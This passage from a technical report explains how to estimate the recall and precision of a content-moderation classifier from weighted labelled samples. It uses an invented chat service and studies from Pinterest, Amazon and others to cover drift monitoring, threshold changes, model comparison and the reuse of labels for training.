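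Day and colleagues also used multiple imputation. They predicted each missing diagnosis from the test results, filled it in at random according to the predicted probability, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. They regard the agreement between the methods as support for both, but the support is weak because both methods assume that the test results fully explain who had a biopsy. The imputation model also has to predict the risk for men with three negative results mainly from data on men with at least one positive result.

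### Estimating weights from an item's features

If nobody recorded how the labelled items were chosen, an analyst can try to estimate the weights by comparing those items with the full population. Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, tested this on 1,620 ten-second recordings from 15 kinds of place. They treated only 50 to 1,550 of the recordings as labelled and tried to estimate a classifier's accuracy on all 1,620, repeating this 500 times.

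One method trains a logistic regression to distinguish the labelled recordings from the full collection. A labelled recording gets a high weight if it resembles many recordings in the collection but few of the labelled ones. The other two, kernel density estimation and nearest neighbours, compare how densely recordings cluster around it in each set. The results depended on how the labelled recordings had been chosen:

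| How the recordings were chosen | Effect of the estimated weights |
|---|---|
| Each as different as possible from those already chosen | Logistic weights brought a low estimate close to the truth with up to 300 labels; the others corrected it only partly |
| The central recording of each cluster | Logistic weights gave an estimate that was much too high; the others stayed close to the truth |
| Those the classifier was least sure about | No method corrected the bias |

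An operator who did not know the true accuracy could not tell which method to trust. The failure in the last row probably arises because recordings the classifier was confident about could not be selected until the labelled set was large, so no labelled recording could represent them. The conditions were also favourable, because selection depended only on features the analyst could see. User reports also depend on the true label, and this kind of weighting would not remove the resulting bias.

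An estimate from 100 random recordings has a standard error of at most five percentage points, which the operator can calculate from the sample, whereas the error left by badly estimated weights has no such limit. Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues nevertheless call random sampling highly unreliable because its estimates varied so much between repetitions.

### Combining reports with a random sample

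Labels from reports can still put an upper limit on recall. In the example, the 307 reported misses mean that recall is at most 8,000/8,307, or 96.3%, so the naive estimate of 99.5% from a matched sample is too high. Reports can also reveal new kinds of error. If a report contains unfamiliar slang, an analyst can search the whole rejected pool for it and have people review every match. Similarly, an extra search term in the patent case found 28 relevant documents that the elusion sample had missed.

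To include these labels in an estimate of recall, the operator puts all reviewed conversations in one stratum, gives each a weight of one, and draws a random sample from the rest. Kim and Tam (2020), in *Data integration by combining big data and survey sample data*, show that this requires no assumption about how the existing labels arose, because the reviewed conversations represent only themselves and the random sample represents everything else.

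| Stratum | Conversations | Labelled | Misses found | Weight | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported and reviewed | 3,117 | 3,117 | 307 | 1 | 307 |
| Other rejected conversations | 986,883 | 10,000 | 37 | 98.7 | 3,651 |
| Total | 990,000 | 13,117 | 344 | | 3,958 |

This gives the correct recall of 66.9%. If the operator had pooled all 13,117 labels and given them equal weight, estimated recall would have been 23.6%.

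The reports found 8% of the misses, which reduces the standard error of the estimate by only about 4%. When misses are rare, the standard error is roughly proportional to the square root of the share of misses still to be found. Lyles, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics*, simulated a more favourable situation, a community of 500 people in which 25 on average had a disease and voluntary testing found about 55% of the cases. Estimating the number of cases from a random sample of 50 people gave a standard error of 14.8, and adding the voluntary tests reduced it to 9.9.

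Lyles and colleagues draw the random sample after voluntary testing has closed, so that neither can influence the other. The chat service should likewise finish its reviews and searches, finalize the list of reviewed conversations, and only then draw the sample. Reported conversations that nobody has reviewed stay with the other rejected conversations. The people who handle complaints may apply a looser standard than the sample's labellers. If so, the operator should have the reported conversations labelled again under the written definition.

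The same method works for appeals and helps more there. The 800 appealed flags, 400 of them wrong, form one stratum, and the operator labels a random 500 of the other 9,200. About 87 of the 500 will be wrong, which implies about 1,600 wrong flags among the 9,200. Estimated precision is then 80%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for 500 labels drawn from all the flags.

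## Repeating the measurement and reusing labelled samples

A recall estimate describes the period its sample came from, so an operator has to measure again to find out whether a classifier is getting worse. Labels are expensive, so the operator may want to reuse old ones for later periods, new thresholds, other models and training. Some of these uses are sound if the operator keeps the original sampling weights, but others make the classifier look better than it is.

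### A fresh sample each period

Rerunning an unchanged classifier on last month's labelled conversations will give last month's recall, however much the traffic has changed. The operator therefore needs a new probability sample each period. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro assume that the operator draws such samples in regular batches and does not feed the labels straight into retraining.

For measurements to be comparable, the definition of a positive has to stay the same. If the invented chat service began to count veiled threats in June, and its classifier had never learned to detect them, measured recall would fall although the classifier had not changed. The operator can compare the two months by having May's sample relabelled under the new definition. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues record which version of a policy and prompt produced each label at Pinterest, and periodically relabel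 old samples. Mixing a few old conversations into each new batch also helps detect changes in how labellers apply the same definition.

Estimates from small samples can vary widely from month to month even when nothing has changed. If the chat service labels 500 random rejected conversations a month and its true recall stays at 66.9%, estimated recall will drop by ten points or more from one month to the next about a third of the time. The operator should compute an interval for the difference between the two months' estimates before concluding that recall has declined.

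Suppose new slang in the second month adds positives that the classifier misses, while it still finds 8,000 true positives. The next table shows how far recall would have to fall for a test at the 5% level to detect the change 80% of the time.

| Rejected conversations labelled each month | Expected misses, first month | Expected misses, second month | Recall falls from 66.9% to about |
|---|---|---|---|
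| 500 | 2 | 13 | 24% |
| 2,500 | 10 | 28 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 40 | 70 | 54% |
| 20,000 | 80 | 120 | 57% |

With 500 labels, the number of missed positives would have to rise more than sixfold to be detected. Even with 20,000 labels a month, an operator would often miss a fall of five points. An operator with a small budget might do better to combine several months and compare quarters, though this would mean learning about a decline later.

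Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds that hold at every check simultaneously, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a limit set in advance, such as 5%. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the model's average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on its original error by more than a chosen tolerance. It narrows these bounds with the difference estimator described earlier, and the guarantee holds however poor the predictions are.

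The monitor tracks an average since deployment, so one bad month after eleven good ones moves that average by only a twelfth of the monthly change. The method also applies to average errors, so the chat service could use it to track the share of all conversations that are missed positives, but not to track recall directly.

### Detectable changes and drift at Pinterest

Pinterest's score-based sampling, described earlier, produces a new estimate of rule-breaking content every day. To detect changes, Dobi and colleagues compare averages over two seven-day windows. If the daily errors are independent, the smallest relative change they can detect 80% of the time is about

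0.76 × h/θ,

where h is the half-width of the daily 95% interval and θ is the prevalence. In three policy areas, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the detectable change was between 5% and 6.5% of the prevalence. The system alerts the person on call when a weekly shift exceeds the limit for its area.

Errors on neighbouring days are often correlated, so Dobi and colleagues treat the formula as a best case and check it against past fluctuations. If the correlation were 0.5 between consecutive days and halved with each further day, the variance of a weekly average would be about 2.4 times as large as the formula assumes. In many policy areas, changing topics and inconsistent labelling decisions cause more of the daily variation than sampling does, and more labels would not reduce the variation they cause.

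The scores that guide the sampling can also become outdated. Dobi and colleagues tested this in their simulation by making the scores worse at separating rule-breaking posts from harmless ones, without changing the posts.

| Deterioration of the scores | Relative bias in prevalence | Interval width | Share of sample breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2% | 1.00 | 1.9% |
| Moderate | 0.0% | 1.27 | 1.2% |
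| Severe | +0.2% | 1.63 | 0.8% |

The bias was negligible because the weights came from the same scores the system had used to draw the sample. Worse scores only widened the intervals, by 27% and 63%. But even in the severe case, only about 0.3% of the rule-breaking posts scored below 0.05, so the simulation did not test new kinds of violation that score near zero.

When Pinterest replaces the scoring model, the team runs the measurement with both the old and the new scores, and optionally without scores. The estimates should agree within their uncertainty, and in production the differences have mostly been small changes in interval width. Comparing the estimates can catch a mistake in the weights, but it requires large samples. If the chat service drew two samples of 1,000 rejected conversations, each with the Neyman split, its two recall estimates could differ by 20 percentage points by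 chance.

### When the threshold moves

Old labels can show how the classifier would have performed at a different threshold on the same traffic, because changing the threshold changes the predictions but not the scores or the true labels. Each labelled conversation must keep its original weight, because the weight depends on how the conversation was sampled.

Suppose the chat service lowers its threshold and flags another 9,900 conversations, 1,980 of which are positive. On average, the new threshold will flag five of the 500 rejected conversations in the matched sample, and one of those five will be a positive that the old threshold missed.

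| | Labelled | Positive | Original weight | Positives represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at both thresholds | 500 | 400 | 20 | 8,000 |
| Newly flagged | 5 | 1 | 1,980 | 1,980 |
| Still rejected | 495 | 1 | 1,980 | 1,980 |

The new threshold catches more positives, but only 9,980 of the 19,900 conversations it flags are true positives. Precision is now 50.2% and recall is 83.4%.

A common mistake is to recompute the weights from the new flags. The sample now contains 505 flagged conversations, so a script might give each a weight of 19,900/505 = 39.4. The positive that the old threshold missed would then represent 39 conversations instead of 1,980. Estimated precision would be 79.4% and recall 88.9%, and the operator would conclude that lowering the threshold had barely reduced precision.

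Recomputing the weights causes an even larger error when the threshold is raised. If the service flagged only the 5,000 highest-scored conversations, 96% of them correctly, true recall would be 40.1%. The 250 labelled conversations that were no longer flagged would include 160 positives, each with a weight of 20. Recomputing would raise each of those weights to 1,327 and reduce estimated recall to 2.2%.

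Checking that the weights add up to the pool sizes would not reveal the mistake, because the recomputed weights still add up to the sizes of the new pools. A better check is whether the estimated number of positives in the traffic stays the same, since it should not change with the threshold. The estimate stays at 11,960 with the original weights but rises to about 17,800 when the weights are recomputed after the threshold is lowered.

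*Changing strata mid-stream* (2020), a statistics blog post, explains that merging strata can cause bias but splitting them does not, because splitting never gives the same weight to items with different chances of selection. The new flagged pool merges the old one with part of the old rejected pool, so the operator could avoid this bias by treating the three rows of the table as separate strata.

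Even with correct weights, the estimate can depend heavily on a few labels. Estimated precision would have been 40.2% if none of the five newly flagged conversations in the sample had been positive, and 60.1% if two had been. Business surveys have a related problem with "stratum jumpers", businesses that turn out to belong in a different stratum from the one they were sampled in. *Estimation of domain means from business surveys* (Xu, Landsman and Graubard, 2021) reports that these can cause extreme variation in weights and skewed estimates in small groups. Before lowering a threshold, the operator should label a few hundred conversations from the range of scores that would be newly flagged.

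### Comparing two models on one sample

A sample designed around one model can give misleading results when used to compare that model with another. Suppose the chat service is considering replacing its classifier, A, with a new model, B, which flags 12,000 conversations. The next table divides the traffic by the two models' decisions and shows what the usual matched sample of A's flagged and rejected conversations would contain on average.

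| Flagged by | Conversations | Positives | Labelled in A's matched sample | Positives in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 7,500 | 6,800 | 375 | 340 |
| A only | 2,500 | 1,200 | 125 | 60 |
| B only | 4,500 | 2,400 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Neither | 985,500 | 1,560 | 497.7 | 0.8 |

B finds 9,200 of the 11,960 positives, so its recall is 76.9%, ten percentage points above A's. But if the operator used only the positives that A had flagged, they would estimate A's recall at 100% and B's at 85%. Naive estimates from the whole matched sample would be almost identical to these, at 99.5% for A and 85% for B.

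The weights remove this bias on average, but the positives that only B catches are among the items A rejected, which are sampled at a low rate. About 30% of matched samples would contain none of these positives. In those samples, B would appear to find roughly 6,800 positives compared with A's 8,000, and the operator would probably keep the worse model.

The operator can treat the four combinations of the models' decisions as strata and draw a random sample from each. To compare how many positives the models catch, the operator needs labels only from the two groups where they disagree, because conversations where they agree contribute equally to both models' true positives. With 200 labels from each of those two groups, the operator would estimate that B catches 1,200 more positives than A, with a 95% interval of about 850 to 1,550.

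To express the difference as percentage points of recall, the operator also needs the total number of positives, including those that both models missed. The ratio of the two recalls does not require that total because, as Tripathi, Jagannathan and Dhamodharaswamy point out in *Estimating Precisions for Multiple Binary Classifiers Under Limited Samples*, it equals the ratio of the models' true positives. The operator can calculate each model's true positives by multiplying its precision by its number of flags. Here the ratio is 9,200/8,000, or 1.15. Once the operator has estimated one model's recall with labels from its rejected pool, they can use these ratios to estimate the recall of every other model on the same traffic.

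Tripathi and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate the precision of several classifiers with fewer labels. To evaluate a second model, they reuse the labels of items that both models flagged and add a random sample of the second model's other flags, keeping the two groups in the same proportion as among all its flags. B also flagged 375 of the chat service's 500 labelled flags from A. B's other flags are 60% as numerous as the shared ones, so the operator would label 225 of them and could estimate B's precision from 600 labels.

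In their simulations, reusing labelled samples reduced the number of new labels needed for the second classifier by 33% on average. The saving was about 84% when each model shared 85% of its flags with the other, but only about 5% when one model shared 5% of its flags. They could not apply the method to the false omission rate, because one model's rejected items have little overlap with another's flags.

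### Earlier evidence on reusing test sets

Test data collected by one model can hide an improvement, as a study at Amazon illustrates. *AB/BA analysis* (Petegrosso, Baderdinni and colleagues, 2022) examined the software that listens for a smart speaker's wake word. To protect privacy, the devices collect audio only when the software detects the word, so nobody can sample the wake words it missed.

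They gave the old and new models to random groups of users at the same time, then ran each model on the audio that the other had collected. The recall ratio is the share of A's true detections that B also finds, divided by the share of B's true detections that A also finds. For the chat service's models, this would be 85% divided by 73.9%, or 1.15 again.

In one deployment, with about 7,000 labels per model, the new model's recall was 16% higher than the old model's in relative terms. A standard test set collected using current and older models had shown a gain of only 3%. This is one case, and the test set may have differed from live use in other ways, but collecting it this way would produce a gap in this direction. The method gives no information about words that both models miss.

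Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, found that reusing a labelled sample can work fairly well between similar models. They used score-based sampling to estimate the F1 scores of three image classifiers, treating each of 1,000 image categories as a separate yes-or-no task. When they evaluated one classifier with a sample chosen for another, the mean squared error was at most twice what it was with a sample chosen for the classifier being evaluated.

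All three classifiers were trained on the same small set of labelled images, and Poms and colleagues suggest drawing a separate sample for a substantially different model. They also sampled only from the highest-scoring images, which they acknowledge can miss some positives. For the chat service, sampling this way would exclude the positives that B catches but A scores very low, and those positives may be the main reason to switch.

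### Reusing one calibration across experiments

Pinterest also reuses labels to compare versions of its service in experiments, in which random groups of users, called arms, see different versions. Measuring each arm separately every day would take too many labels. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, describe a cheaper method:

1. They divide posts into buckets by model score and use the daily labelled sample to estimate what share of views in each bucket goes to the category of interest.
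2. For each arm, they count how its views are distributed across the buckets.
3. They multiply each bucket's estimated share by the arm's proportion of views in that bucket, and add up the results.

The second and third steps need no new labels, so the system can cover about 250 arms a day. In roughly 300 comparisons with estimates from direct labelling by a language model, the method's 95% interval contained the direct estimate 92% of the time and overlapped the direct estimate's own interval 96% of the time.

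The method assumes that a bucket contains the same share of positives in every arm. Xu and colleagues note that this can fail between subject areas, because AI-generated images may be more common among art posts than among home decor posts with the same score. The assumption could also be less accurate in an experiment that filters posts by score. In one such experiment, direct labelling showed that two categories had fallen by 19.4% and 23.5%, while the bucket method gave 27.0% and 36.0%. Chance may explain part of the gap, but both bucket estimates were too high.

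Xu and colleagues also report that the method detects relative changes of 2% to 5%. In one experiment, direct labelling found no significant difference between the arms, but the bucket method gave a lower estimate for the treatment arm so consistently from day to day that the p-value was below 0.001. This is strong evidence that the arms' scores differed, but weaker evidence that the true prevalence did, because every day's calculation used the same bucket estimates and would repeat any error in them.

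The chat service could use the same method between its own labelled samples. If twice as many conversations fell just below the threshold, the estimated number of missed positives would rise immediately. But positives with new wording that scored near zero would go unnoticed until fresh labels updated the bucket estimates.

### Labels used for training or tuning

Missed positives found in an audit are valuable for retraining, but a classifier trained on them cannot be fairly evaluated on the same sample. Suppose the chat service labels 10,000 random rejected conversations, finds 40 missed positives and retrains on all of them. The new model may learn to flag all 40, in which case the old sample would contain no misses and estimated recall would be 100%. If the new model also caught a quarter of the 3,920 misses outside the sample and kept all its earlier true positives, its true recall would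 be only 75.4%.

Tuning a threshold on the sample used to measure performance causes a milder version of the same problem. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) selects a threshold on 400 prompts for a classifier that saves computation, reports results on the same prompts, and warns that these results are therefore mildly optimistic. Its rule chose the point at which estimated performance just met the target, and a chance overestimate makes a threshold more likely to meet it.

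The bias is largest when the sample has few positives. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) drew simulated studies of 100 to 1,000 people from a pool of 44,503, about 10% of whom had major depression. Choosing the best cut-off in each simulated study exaggerated the questionnaire's sensitivity, and the error shrank as the studies grew. They cite similar work on another depression questionnaire, where the average overestimate was seven percentage points with 100 people and one point with 1,000.

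Choosing between models has the same effect. If ten candidates all had a true recall of 66.9%, and their estimates were independent with standard errors of five points, the highest estimate would average about 75%. The overestimate is usually smaller when all the candidates share one sample, because their errors tend to rise and fall together.

Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification*, describe a practice that was common in legal document review, in which reviewers kept adding training documents and retesting on one held-out set until the estimate reached a target. This biased the final estimate upward, even though the test documents were kept out of training, because reviewers were more likely to stop after an overestimate than after an underestimate. The paper proposes finishing the classifier by any method, choosing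 the size of the final test, and then drawing a fresh random sample and using it once. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a procedure for reusing one held-out set, and describes collecting a fresh set each time as the only safe approach known before then.

An operator who needs one batch of labels for both training and measurement should split it at random within each stratum before using any of it. If half of the 10,000 rejected conversations go to training, each of the 5,000 held back gets a weight of 198 instead of 99, and the standard error of the estimated number of misses will be about 1.4 times as large. Each user's conversations should stay on the same side of the split, because a near-copy of a training example would make the test too easy.

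It is often better to keep the whole random sample for testing and train on user reports and extra near misses, which are less useful for estimating recall. Once the operator has reported a month's results and no longer needs that month's sample to compare models, they can train on its labels too, provided they test the retrained model on a fresh sample.
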